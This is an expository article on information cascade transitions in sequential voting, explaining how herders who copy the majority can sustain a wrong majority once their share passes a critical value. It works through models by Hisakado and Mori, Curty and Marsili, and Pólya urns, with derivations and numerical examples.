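# Information cascade transitions in sequential voting: herders, independents and the Ising model

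## What is the voting model, and which ideas does it rest on?

An information cascade transition is a change in how a long line of people collectively choose, one after another, between a right and a wrong option. Some judge for themselves, and the others copy what most people before them chose. While the copiers are few, a majority for the right option always emerges. Once their share passes a critical value, a majority for the wrong option can also form and last, however many more people join the line. This can happen even if the people who judge for themselves are right more often than not. Masato Hisakado, then at Standard & Poor's in Tokyo, and Shintaro Mori, a physicist at Kitasato University, developed the theory in a series of papers from about 2010 on. They took the question from economic research on herd behaviour that dates back to the early 1990s. Their methods come from statistical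 physics, where a similar change occurs in the Ising model, a simplified magnet whose atoms point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours.

### Six votes

Suppose six people answer the same two-choice question in turn, and each sees how many earlier people chose each answer. The first two choose the wrong answer, and the other four choose the correct one. Hisakado and Mori (2011) use this sequence to illustrate their model in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*. An *independent* ignores the earlier votes and chooses the correct answer with probability q, which is at least 1/2. A *herder* knows nothing about the question and relies only on the votes they can see. Each new voter is a herder with probability p and an independent with probability 1 − p.

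In the 2011 paper, herders always vote with the visible majority and toss a coin in a tie. Hisakado and Mori call them *digital herders*, because their behaviour switches abruptly when the lead changes hands. The chance that the next voter picks the correct option then has only three possible values:

- p + (1 − p)q when the correct option leads
- p/2 + (1 − p)q when the count is level
- (1 − p)q when the correct option trails

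With p = 0.4 and q = 2/3, these come to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Voter | Count so far (correct–wrong) | Chance of a correct vote | Actual vote | Could this be a herder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | 0.6 | wrong | yes, after a coin toss |
| 2 | 0–1 | 0.4 | wrong | yes |
| 3 | 0–2 | 0.4 | correct | no |
| 4 | 1–2 | 0.4 | correct | no |
| 5 | 2–2 | 0.6 | correct | yes, after a coin toss |
| 6 | 3–2 | 0.8 | correct | yes |

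Voters 3 and 4 must be independents, since a herder would have joined the wrong majority. The others could be either. Multiplying the chances of the six actual votes (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8) gives a probability of about 1.8 percent for this exact sequence. The size of a lead doesn't affect the calculation, because a digital herder follows the majority whether it leads by one vote or a thousand.

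After the sixth vote, the share of correct votes, z, is 4/6. The theory is mostly about Z, the value this share approaches after very many votes. Both depend on chance, so two lines of voters with the same p and q can end at different values of Z.

Hisakado and Mori also limit how far back a voter can look. The *window* r is the number of most recent votes a voter sees. If r is infinite, everyone sees all earlier votes, as in the table. With r = 3, voter 5 would see one wrong vote followed by two correct ones, so a herder in that position would vote correctly without needing the coin.

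Hisakado and Mori first modelled a weaker form of copying in *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model* (2009). They drew on Keynes's beauty contest, an imaginary newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find most beautiful. The model's "copycats", called *analog herders* in later papers, choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. If the correct option has one vote and the other has two, an analog herder still picks the correct one a third of the time, while a digital herder never does.

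### Condorcet's theorem

Without herders, the model reduces to Condorcet's jury theorem. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, argued that majorities of modestly competent people are very reliable. As formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability, above 1/2, of being right, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether any other is. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

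For q = 2/3, a single voter is right 67 percent of the time, a majority of three 74 percent, a majority of five 79 percent, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9 percent. Larger groups do better because of the law of large numbers. Independent votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, so the share of correct votes settles at q, which is above one half. In the voting model's notation, Z = q when p = 0.

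Copying violates the assumption that votes are independent. In the example with p = 0.4, voter 2 is right with probability 0.8 if voter 1 was right and 0.4 if voter 1 was wrong. Errors then come in runs, and adding voters no longer guarantees that the errors cancel out.

Votes can also be statistically dependent when people never see each other's votes. Jurors who hear the same misleading witness, for example, tend to err together. A partial fix is to require independence only given the evidence and circumstances that voters share, and competence in all such circumstances. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fails when votes influence one another directly, as they do here. Its examples of direct influence include a model in which each of the other voters copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. A leader's mistake is fixed from the start, but herders follow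 a running count that independents keep adding to, so later votes may still outweigh an early mistake.

### Information cascades

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that people who reason well can still end up copying a mistake forever. An *information cascade* begins when a person who has seen the earlier choices does best to follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

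*Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (Hino, Irie and colleagues, 2015) sets out a simplified version of the argument with two urns before reporting a laboratory experiment. Urn A holds six red balls and three blue ones, and urn B holds three red and six blue. An experimenter picks one of the urns at random and keeps its identity hidden. Each participant in turn privately sees one ball from that urn and publicly guesses which urn it is, and everyone hears the earlier guesses. The ball is the participant's *private signal*, and it points to the right urn with probability q = 2/3.

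Voter 1 can only follow the ball he or she draws. Voter 2 can infer the colour of that ball from voter 1's guess. If voter 2's own ball has the other colour, the evidence is balanced, and in the simplified version voter 2 follows his or her own ball. After two votes, the guesses are either one each or two to nil. If they are one each, the two balls cancel out and voter 3 is in the same position as voter 1.

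Suppose instead that both said A. Each red ball doubles the odds in favour of A, so before looking at a ball voter 3 should put the odds at 4 to 1. A blue ball halves them to 2 to 1, which still favours A, so voter 3 says A with either colour. Voter 4 knows this, learns nothing from voter 3's guess, and faces the same odds of 4 to 1, as does everyone after. Once one option leads by two votes, no single private signal can change a voter's guess, so later guesses add no new evidence.

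The chance that the cascade is a correct one follows from taking voters in pairs. Call it C, and start from a level count. With probability q² the next two voters both receive correct signals and a correct cascade begins. With probability (1 − q)² both signals are wrong and a wrong cascade begins. With the remaining probability, 2q(1 − q), the signals split, the count is level again, and the chance of an eventual correct cascade is once more C. Hence

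C = q² + 2q(1 − q)C.

Since 1 − 2q(1 − q) is the same as q² + (1 − q)², the solution is

C = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

For q = 2/3 this is (4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5, so an endless line of rational people settles on the wrong urn one time in five. This 80 percent accuracy is barely better than the 79 percent of five independent jurors with the same signals. Hino and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix, but their main text misprints the denominator as q² + (1 − q²), which equals 1 and would make the crowd less accurate than a single ball.

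In the original 1992 paper, a person in voter 2's position whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin instead, and so sometimes joins voter 1 despite a contrary signal. Some leads of two then rest on a single correct or incorrect signal, and the chance of a correct cascade falls to q(q + 1) / (2(1 − q + q²)), or 5/7 for q = 2/3. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), compares this with the case where people see each other's signals as well as their choices. Evidence then keeps accumulating, and later people almost surely choose correctly. Whatever the quality of the signals, a crowd that sees only choices achieves less than half of the possible gain in accuracy over following one's own signal alone. For q = 2/3 it achieves a seventh.

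The order in which signals arrive can also determine whether a cascade is correct. Two correct signals followed by two wrong ones start a correct cascade, but the reverse order starts a wrong one.

Hisakado and Mori took the information cascade from earlier work but changed how the voters decide. In the cascade model, every voter has a private signal and works out when to disregard it. Hisakado and Mori instead use herders, who have no signal, and independents, who never consult the vote count. Voters without evidence have a precedent in economics. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some people in Abhijit Banerjee's herding model, also from 1992, receive no signal. Unlike independents, though, the people in Banerjee's model who have a signal still look at what others did.

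Dividing the voters this way has a large effect on the dynamics. A rational cascade cuts off the flow of evidence, so a wrong one can never correct itself without outside news. In the herder model, a fraction 1 − p of the votes always carries new evidence, which constantly pushes against a wrong lead. The drawback is that Hisakado and Mori assume copying, whereas Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch derived it from the voters' wish to be right. Whether people copy in this way has to be tested by experiment.

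### What makes it a phase transition

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, describes a *phase transition* as a change from one kind of behaviour to another, such as the melting of ice. An *order parameter* is a quantity that tracks this change. Here, it is zero in one phase and positive in the other. In a magnet, it is the size of the magnetization, which measures how much the atoms line up. Without an outside magnetic field, the magnetization is zero above a critical temperature. Below that temperature, the atoms align one way or the other, so the magnetization has two possible values, equal in size and opposite in sign. A transition is first-order if the order parameter jumps from zero to a finite value, and continuous if it grows from zero without a jump.

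For the voting model, Hisakado and Mori use the variance of Z as the order parameter. Imagine running the whole endless line of voters many times over with the same p and q, and comparing the final shares. In the *one-peak phase* all runs end at the same share and the variance is zero. In the *two-peak phase* some runs end at a share z₊ with a correct majority, the good equilibrium, and others at a share z₋ with a wrong majority, the bad equilibrium. If a fraction β of the runs ends well, then

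Var(Z) = β(1 − β)(z₊ − z₋)²,

which is positive as long as both outcomes occur. The information cascade transition is the passage from zero to positive variance as p increases past its critical value, p_c.

The simple urn model has no transition by this test. Its runs end with practically everybody right or practically everybody wrong, so Z is 1 or 0 and the variance is C(1 − C), or 0.16 for q = 2/3. The variance shrinks smoothly as signals improve but stays positive for every q below 1. Both outcomes are possible throughout that range, so there is no value of q at which the second one first appears. Hino and colleagues therefore state that the simple model has no phase transition.

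A sharp transition also requires infinitely many votes. After t votes, the probability of any particular sequence is a product of t factors like those in the table above, each a linear function of p. The variance of z is a finite sum of such terms, so it is a polynomial in p and has no kink at p_c or anywhere else. A kink can develop only in the limit of infinitely many votes. Kadanoff gives the corresponding argument for magnets, where all thermodynamic quantities derive from a sum of exponentials, one for each arrangement of the atoms. A finite sum of exponentials is smooth. The curve steepens as the number of atoms grows, and it becomes a true jump only in the infinite limit.

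A sharp phase transition needs an infinity somewhere in the system, a general principle that Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, calls the "extended singularity theorem". Physicists at a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals could not settle whether the standard sum could account for a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

A wrong majority in a finite group proves little, because five independents with q = 2/3 produce one 21 percent of the time without any copying. A spread of outcomes is equally weak evidence, since z still has a variance of about 0.002 after 100 independent votes. The phases differ in whether the variance of z keeps falling towards zero as voting continues or levels off above it. Laboratory urn experiments use sequences of about sixty people, so they can only address this question by extrapolation.

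### A forerunner

*Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* (Curty and Marsili, 2006) introduced the first model to connect herders and independents with a phase transition. In this model, each of N people must forecast whether some event will happen. An informed forecaster has a private signal that is right with probability q. A herder starts with a random guess, picks an odd number K of other people at random, and adopts the majority forecast among them. Because those people may also be herders, whose forecasts can change, randomly chosen herders update their forecasts one at a time until no forecast changes.

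Nobody in this population has both a private signal and a sample of peers. Curty and Marsili justify this by arguing that if either kind of information is expensive to gather, people will gather only one. The same reasoning would support the split between herders and independents in the voting model.

Two equations describe where the process can come to rest. Let s be the share of herders who end up right, and z the share of the whole population. Then

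z = (1 − p)q + ps,

because informed forecasters are right with probability q and herders with probability s. A herder is right when more than half of the K sampled forecasts are right, so

s = Σ C(K, g) zᵍ (1 − z)ᴷ⁻ᵍ, summed over g from (K + 1)/2 to K,

where C(K, g) is the number of ways to choose g people out of K. When p is small the equations have one solution, with most herders right. Above a critical p they have three. The highest and the lowest are stable, and the one between them is an unstable watershed.

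In simulations with K = 11 and q = 0.55, herders did better than the informed forecasters when there were few of them, because a majority of eleven weak signals is more reliable than one weak signal. Adding herders at first made the others more accurate, because they were now sampling people who did better than the informed. Beyond a certain share of herders, most of them were wrong in some runs. Veglio and Marsili (2007), in *Stochastic analysis of an agent-based model*, place this change at around half the population for these values. They describe the herders' success rate as a particle moved by random noise in a landscape with two valleys, and calculate the probability that it settles in each.

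Curty and Marsili also ask who would choose to be a herder, which Hisakado and Mori leave open by treating p as given. People switch to herding as long as it is more rewarding than seeking information. The switching stops only when all but a small fraction of the population, of order 1/√N, are herders. Nearly everyone then makes the same forecast, which is wrong with probability 1 − q, the same as for one person with one signal.

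Hisakado and Mori took the digital herder from Curty and Marsili's model and put it in a different process. Curty and Marsili's forecasters act in no particular order and revise their forecasts until they settle. In the voting model, people vote one after another in an endless line, and each person votes once and can't change the vote. This difference affects how a wrong majority arises. Curty and Marsili's herders all start with random guesses, which split almost evenly in a large population. From that starting point the herders reach a correct majority unless almost everybody is a herder, so a wrong majority is a possible final state for a wide range of p but is rarely reached. A line of voters always begins with a few people, however long it gets. Chance decides which side leads among them, and its effect does not average out as more people vote.

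## How does copying the majority make a lasting wrong majority possible?

When each voter sees all earlier votes, we need to track only the lead, the number of correct votes minus the number of wrong ones. Each new vote moves the lead up or down by one. In *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model*, Hisakado and Mori (2012) treat the lead as a random walk, a path in which each step depends on chance. In the simplest random walks, the odds of a step up are the same everywhere. With digital herders, these odds depend on which option is ahead, because all herders change sides when the lead changes sign.

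If q = 0.6 and half the voters are herders, the next vote is correct with probability 0.8 when the correct option is ahead, and its lead grows by 0.6 per vote on average. When the correct option is behind, the next vote is correct with probability 0.3, and it falls further behind by 0.4 per vote on average. Either majority therefore tends to grow. With 10 percent herders, the two probabilities are 0.64 and 0.54. The correct option then gains an average of 0.28 per vote when it is ahead and 0.08 when it is behind, so a wrong majority tends to shrink until it is gone.

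### The critical share of herders

While the wrong option leads, only independents vote correctly, so the chance of a correct vote is (1 − p)q. A wrong lead tends to shrink if this chance is above 1/2 and to grow if it is below. The dividing line is (1 − p)q = 1/2, and solving for p gives

p_c = 1 − 1/(2q).

For q = 0.6 this is 1/6. In a group of 100 independents and 20 herders, the independents cast about 60 correct votes and 40 wrong ones. If all 20 herders vote for the wrong option, the result is a 60–60 tie, and replacing one independent with a herder gives the wrong option a majority. A wrong majority can last once the herders outnumber the surplus of correct over wrong votes among the independents.

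More accurate independents produce a larger surplus, so p_c rises with q, from 3/8 at q = 0.8 to its maximum of 1/2 at q = 1. Even if independents never err, digital herders who make up more than half of the population can outvote them forever if the wrong option gets ahead. With q = 1, the wrong option can get ahead only when a herder tosses a coin at a tie, for instance as the first voter.

At the other extreme, independents with q = 1/2 know nothing, and p_c is zero. Hisakado and Mori wrote in 2011 that the transition disappears in this limit. Mori and Hisakado (2014) specify in *Finite-size scaling analysis of binary stochastic processes* that the line is then in the two-peak phase for every p above zero.

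A correct lead can last however few herders there are. While the correct option leads, the next vote is correct with probability p + (1 − p)q, which is above 1/2 whenever q is. Herders then vote the same way as most independents.

The long-run shares follow directly. Once the lead has changed sign for the last time, every later vote is correct with the same probability, so by the law of large numbers the share of correct votes settles at that probability. The two possible values are

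- z₊ = p + (1 − p)q in the good equilibrium
- z₋ = (1 − p)q in the bad equilibrium, which exists only for p above p_c

The two possible shares of correct votes differ by exactly p, the proportion of herders, because the herders all vote correctly in one case and all vote wrongly in the other. At p = 0.5 the shares are 0.8 and 0.3. The wrong majority lasts but is far from unanimous, because independents still vote correctly 60 percent of the time.

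Digital herders ignore the size of the majority, though someone who knew p and q could use it to tell whether the majority was right. The winning option gets 80 percent of the votes if it is correct and 70 percent if it is wrong.

The *response function*, the probability that the next voter chooses correctly given the current share z, gives the same condition for p_c. For digital herders it is a step function, equal to (1 − p)q when z is below 1/2 and p + (1 − p)q when z is above. A share can last only if the response to it equals the share itself. With 10 percent herders, the lower step is at 0.54. But a share of 0.54 is a correct majority, so the herders would join it and push the share up to 0.64. A wrong majority can last only if the lower step is below 1/2.

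The argument depends on herders changing sides abruptly, because analog herders never sustain a wrong majority if there are any independents with q above 1/2. It also depends on voters seeing all previous votes. According to *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model* (2014), a group whose members see only a fixed number of recent votes has no transition and swings between the two equilibria.

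### The probability of a wrong majority

Above p_c, a line ends in the good or the bad equilibrium depending on which option takes the lead after the last tie. The probability follows from the gambler's ruin problem, a standard exercise about a gambler who wins or loses one dollar in each round and stops when the money is gone. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, proves that a gambler who starts with i dollars and wins each round with probability u, where u is above 1/2, avoids ruin forever with probability

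1 − ((1 − u)/u)ⁱ.

If u is 1/2 or less, the gambler is certain to be ruined. In the voting model, the gambler's fortune is the size of the current lead, u is the chance that the next vote goes to the leading option, and ruin is a tie.

For a lead of one vote the formula has a short derivation. Let ρ be the chance that the lead ever falls back to a tie. With probability 1 − u the next vote produces the tie at once. With probability u the lead grows to two, and then it has to fall by one vote twice, which happens with probability ρ². Hence

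ρ = (1 − u) + uρ²,

and the solutions are ρ = 1 and ρ = (1 − u)/u. To decide between them, Sigman gives the gambler a finite target, solves that problem exactly, and lets the target grow without limit. The smaller solution turns out to be the right one. The chance that a lead of one vote lasts forever is therefore 1 − (1 − u)/u, or 2 − 1/u, when u is above 1/2.

A correct lead grows with probability z₊ at each vote and a wrong lead with probability 1 − z₋. Their chances of escaping from a tie for good are

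- e₊ = 2 − 1/z₊ for a correct lead of one vote
- e₋ = 2 − 1/(1 − z₋) for a wrong lead of one vote, or zero if p is at or below p_c

At a tie, the next vote is correct with probability h = p/2 + (1 − p)q. So a tie leads directly to a lasting correct majority with probability he₊ and to a lasting wrong one with probability (1 − h)e₋. In all other cases the count returns to a tie and everything starts again. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters in the end, and the chance of the good equilibrium is

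β = he₊ / (he₊ + (1 − h)e₋).

At p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, h is 0.55. A correct lead of one vote lasts forever with probability 0.75, and a wrong one with probability 0.57. This gives β = 0.4125 / (0.4125 + 0.2571), or about 0.62, so 38 percent of all lines end with a lasting wrong majority. The denominator, 0.67, is the chance that the count never returns to a tie after the first vote, so in about two thirds of lines the first voter's choice stays ahead forever.

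If p is at or below p_c, e₋ is zero and β is 1. A wrong lead can still arise, but it always returns to a tie, and eventually the correct side takes a lead that it never loses.

For infallible independents (q = 1) and p above 1/2, the formula simplifies to

β = (2 − p)/(1 + p).

With 80 percent herders, the majority ends up right with probability 2/3, so one line in three ends with a wrong majority. Nobody in those lines held a mistaken private view, and all the errors began with coin tosses.

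Hisakado and Mori found these probabilities in their 2011 paper by counting paths. They drew each voting history as a path on a square grid that starts in the lower left corner and goes one step right for a correct vote and one step up for a wrong one. Ties lie on the diagonal. If q = 1, a path that gets below the diagonal goes right forever, because independents and herders then agree. What remains is to count the paths that stay on or above the diagonal. The number of such paths from the corner to the points on the diagonal is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on, a sequence known as the Catalan numbers. They also had to keep track of how often each path touches the diagonal, because the odds are different at a tie. Adding up the paths of all lengths gave them

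β = (4 − 2p) / (3 + √(1 − 4p(1 − p))).

The expression under the root is the square of 1 − 2p, so the root is 1 − 2p for p below 1/2 and 2p − 1 for p above 1/2. The formula gives β = 1 in the first case and β = (2 − p)/(1 + p) in the second. The infinite sum therefore has a kink at the critical point, although each of its terms is a smooth function of p. When independents sometimes err, a path can cross the diagonal any number of times. Hisakado and Mori therefore summed over the crossings, and their longer formula reduces to the gambler's ruin result above.

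### Early votes

The six votes from the opening example (two wrong, then four correct) show how much the first votes in a line can affect the outcome. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the chance of reaching the good equilibrium is 62 percent before anyone has voted. It drops to 26 percent after the first wrong vote and 11 percent after the second. The first correct vote brings it back to 26 percent, and the next levels the count and returns it to 62 percent. It then rises to 90 percent after the fifth vote and 98 percent after the sixth.

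These chances depend only on the size of the lead, not on how many people have voted. A two-vote lead is as safe after two votes as after two million. Early votes matter more because a few of them can create such a lead, after which the vote may never be tied again.

A voter very far down the line is right with probability 0.75 if the first voter is right, and with probability 0.43 if the first voter is wrong. The difference, here 0.32, measures the influence of the first vote, and Mori and Hisakado use it as an alternative order parameter. They show that it is zero for every p up to p_c and positive above p_c. For q = 1 and p above 1/2, it equals (4p − 2)/(1 + p), which reaches 1 when every voter is a herder and repeats the first vote.

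Below p_c, a bad start only delays a correct majority. With 10 percent herders, a wrong lead shrinks by an average of 0.08 votes per voter, so if the first five votes are wrong, it takes about 60 more voters to level the count. Once a correct majority is established, the share of correct votes approaches 0.64, however the first five people voted.

The rule for breaking ties also matters only above p_c, as Hisakado and Mori point out. By the formula for β, the good equilibrium at p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 would have a probability of 84 percent if all herders chose the correct option at a tie instead of tossing a coin, and 36 percent if they all chose the wrong one. Changing the rule can therefore shift this probability by 48 percentage points, even though the rule applies only when the count is exactly level, often just once in an endless line of voters. At p = 0.1, which is below p_c, the rule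 would make no difference to the final share.

### Why some herding helps and more harms

Mean accuracy, the average share of correct votes over many lines, is (1 − p)q + pβ. The first term comes from the independents and the second from the herders. In the long run the herders are all right or all wrong together, so β is also their average accuracy. For q = 0.6, the formulas give the following values.

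| Share of herders, p | Good equilibrium, z₊ | Bad equilibrium, z₋ | Chance of the good one, β | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | none | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | none | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1/6 | 0.67 | none | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Up to p_c, each herder takes the place of an independent who is right 60 percent of the time, and the herder is eventually always right. Herders know nothing themselves, but they copy the majority, and there are enough independents to make sure that the majority is correct. Mean accuracy is then q + p(1 − q), which rises linearly with p and reaches 2/3 at p = 1/6.

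Above p_c, adding herders raises the share of correct votes in lines that end with a correct majority. But it also makes lines more likely to end with a wrong one, and in those lines each additional herder adds a wrong vote. For every q between 1/2 and 1, the loss outweighs the gain even just above p_c, so mean accuracy always peaks at the critical point, where it equals 3/2 − 1/(2q). Even there, herders raise mean accuracy by at most 8.6 percentage points, when q is about 0.71.

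Curty and Marsili's forecasting model also has an accuracy curve that rises and then falls. In *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?*, de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues (2020) attribute the rise to Condorcet's mechanism and the fall to the loss of independence, because followers who are too common mostly imitate one another and no longer pool genuine information. The same explanation applies to the voting model, except that accuracy has no initial rise. Herders in the forecasting model see only small samples, and at first they gain from having other herders in them. Voters who see the whole record already have the best possible guide below p_c, so their accuracy starts at 100 percent and further herding can only lower it.

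Herders are right more often than independents when β is greater than q. At p = 0.5, herders are right 62 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than independents. The advantage disappears when about 54 percent of voters are herders, where β has fallen to 0.6. If voters could choose their type and cared only about being right, they would keep switching to herding until the share of herders reached 54 percent, far above the 17 percent that would be best for the group. Mean accuracy would then be 0.6, the same as with no herders. In Curty and Marsili's model the same switching leaves hardly any independents, but here almost half the voters would remain independent.

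Mean accuracy gives every correct vote equal value. That makes sense when each voter benefits from their own correct choice, as when people choose between two products. A jury or committee needs only a correct majority, and by that standard herding has no benefit in a very long line. By Condorcet's theorem, independents with q = 0.6 are certain to produce a correct majority without herders. Adding herders preserves that certainty up to p_c, but above p_c the majority can be wrong. At p = 0.5, mean accuracy is still slightly higher than without herders, but the majority is wrong in 38 percent of lines.

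### At the critical share

The bad equilibrium is already separate from the good one when it first becomes possible, at p = p_c. Its share of correct votes is then 1/2, while that of the good equilibrium is 1/2 + p_c, or 2/3 for q = 0.6. The transition is still continuous, because the probability of ending up in the bad equilibrium rises from zero. For q = 0.6, this probability is about 3 percent when the share of herders is one percentage point above p_c, and about 10 percent at p = 0.2. The variance of Z, β(1 − β)p², therefore also rises from zero without a jump. The graphs of the variance and mean accuracy both have a kink at p_c, where mean accuracy changes from rising to falling.

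At p_c, a wrong lead is equally likely to grow or shrink with each vote. Such a symmetric walk is certain to return to a tie, but Sigman notes that the average wait is infinite. A line that is one vote behind has about an 8 percent chance of still having a wrong majority after 100 further votes, and about a 0.8 percent chance after 10,000. The lower step of the response function now has a height of exactly 1/2. Nakayama and Mori (2020), in *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn*, call the share of 1/2 an unstable touchpoint. The response equals the share there, but chance eventually carries the line over to the correct side, where the herders switch and pull it away from 1/2.

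Because of these long waits, the transition looks blurred in a finite line of voters. When Hisakado and Mori computed mean accuracy numerically for q = 0.6, the peak was rounder than in the exact solution. Longer lines would sharpen it. The two expected more simulated runs to do so, but more runs only reduce random scatter.

Mori and Hisakado found a better way to locate p_c from lines of limited length. They measured how far down the line the first vote's influence reaches. When the number of votes doubles, this distance less than doubles below p_c and more than doubles above it. The point where it exactly doubles, calculated for lines of 8,000 votes, agrees with 1 − 1/(2q) to within one percent.

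## Why does the shape of the copying rule decide the outcome?

Digital herders always vote with the majority, even if it leads by only one vote. Analog herders choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which can be sensible when popular choices pay less. If there are any independents who vote correctly with probability q above 1/2, a wrong majority among analog herders always disappears eventually, although this can take millions of votes.

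### Pólya's urn

A line of analog herders without independents behaves like Pólya's urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease. The urn starts with one white and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, compares the draws to a doctor's patients, where a white ball means the patient is infected. The first patient is infected with probability 1/2, and if that happens, the probability for the second rises to 2/3.

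In the voting model, the balls are votes. Voting starts with one seed vote for each option, so the first herder has something to copy. The share of correct votes then settles, but the value it settles at is random. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation to understand this.

The order of the votes doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Two correct votes followed by a wrong one have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. A wrong vote followed by two correct ones has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. As a result, every number of correct votes from 0 to 100 is equally likely after 100 votes, and in the long run every share of correct votes between 0 and 1 is too.

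With a correct and b wrong seed votes, the final share Z has a *beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

zᵃ⁻¹(1 − z)ᵇ⁻¹.

If two seed votes are correct and one is wrong, the final share z of correct votes has density 2z. The average final share is 2/3, the same as at the start, but a quarter of all lines end with a wrong majority.

By de Finetti's theorem, the votes have the same probabilities as if Z had first been drawn at random from the beta distribution and everybody had then voted independently, each correct with probability Z. So nobody could tell from a single line of votes whether the voters were analog herders or independents with accuracy Z. Someone could detect the copying only by comparing several lines and finding that they settle at different shares.

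Without seed votes, the outcome is more extreme. If the first herder tosses a coin, as in Mori and Hisakado's version, the second copies that vote with certainty because the record is unanimous, and so does everyone after.

### A few independents are enough

With independents in the line, the response function becomes

f(z) = (1 − p)q + pz.

The response equals the current share of correct votes, z, only at z = q, however small the share of independents. The difference between the response and z is (1 − p)(q − z), so the share of correct votes always tends to move towards q, though only weakly when independents are few. For example, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, if 30 percent of the votes so far are correct, the next vote has a 33 percent chance of being correct.

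Analog herders therefore don't affect the final share. Unlike digital herders below p_c, they can't raise mean accuracy above q, because they only reproduce the majority they see.

Probability theorists knew a version of this result long before the voting model. In an urn that Bernard Friedman proposed in 1949, each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and some of the other. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and 1 of the other, the share of each colour always approaches 1/2, although Pemantle remarks that many people expect a random share or almost all balls of one colour. Apart from the effect of the initial balls, the drawn colours follow the same rule as votes with q = 1/2 and p = 999/1,001. About one voter in 500 is then an independent who votes by tossing a coin, and even so few independents are enough to remove the randomness from the final share.

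### How slowly the share settles

The t-th vote can move the share by at most 1/t. On average, it multiplies the gap between the share and q by 1 − (1 − p)/t. The product of these factors from vote s to vote t is about (s/t)¹⁻ᵖ, so the average gap shrinks by that factor. With p = 0.9 the exponent is only 0.1, so the total number of votes must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the gap.

Suppose the first vote is wrong, there are no seed votes and q = 0.6. With p = 0.5, the average share of correct votes passes 50 percent after about 46 votes. With p = 0.9, it is still 29 percent after 1,000 votes and 44 percent after a million. It passes 50 percent only after about 90 million votes, so the wrong majority looks permanent in any group of realistic size.

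The same factor determines how fast the variance of z falls. Each vote adds a random error, which later votes then gradually reduce. The error from vote s has a variance of about q(1 − q)/s² when it arises, and by vote t this has shrunk by the factor (s/t)²⁻²ᵖ. Adding up the errors of all votes gives roughly

Var(z) ≈ q(1 − q) t²ᵖ⁻² (1 + 2⁻²ᵖ + 3⁻²ᵖ + … + t⁻²ᵖ).

How fast the sum in brackets grows depends on whether p is below or above 1/2. Hisakado and Mori obtained the resulting laws from a differential equation:

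- For p below 1/2, the variance falls as 1/t, and is approximately q(1 − q)/((1 − 2p)t).
- For p = 1/2, it falls as (log t)/t.
- For p above 1/2, it falls as t²ᵖ⁻².

With a minority of analog herders, the variance therefore still falls as 1/t but is larger, for example 2.5 times as large at p = 0.3 and five times at p = 0.4. Once they are the majority, the variance falls more slowly. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 46 times as many votes at p = 0.7, and 100,000 times as many at p = 0.9. Across many lines with p = 0.9, the variance would fall by only 37 percent between the 60th and 600th votes. Such a slow decline could easily be mistaken for a variance that levels off above zero, the sign of the two-peak phase.

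The two regimes also differ in which votes matter most. Below p = 1/2, the sum keeps growing, so new errors always outweigh what remains of the earliest ones. Above 1/2, the sum approaches a finite limit, and most of it comes from the first votes. The distance from the final share then eventually behaves like a random number times tᵖ⁻¹, and that number depends mostly on chance in those first votes. David Freedman found the same change between regimes in Friedman's urn in 1965. Pemantle explains that early fluctuations persist despite later noise if the reinforcement is strong enough.

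Infallible independents are an exception. When q = 1, only herders can vote wrongly, and after the first vote they do so only by copying an earlier mistake. Such copying becomes rarer as the share of correct votes approaches 1. The number of wrong votes grows as tᵖ, so their share falls as tᵖ⁻¹ and the variance of that share as t²ᵖ⁻². This holds for every p between 0 and 1, with no change in behavior at p = 1/2. With p = 0.1 the variance falls as t⁻¹·⁸, much faster than for independent votes that are sometimes wrong.

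### Crossings of the diagonal

Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, generalized Pólya's urn so that the next ball is red with probability f(z), where z is the current share of red balls and f is any continuous function from the unit interval to itself. They proved that the share always settles at a *fixed point*, where f(z) = z. If f stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive probability of settling at any fixed point where the slope of f is below 1, and zero probability where the slope is above 1.

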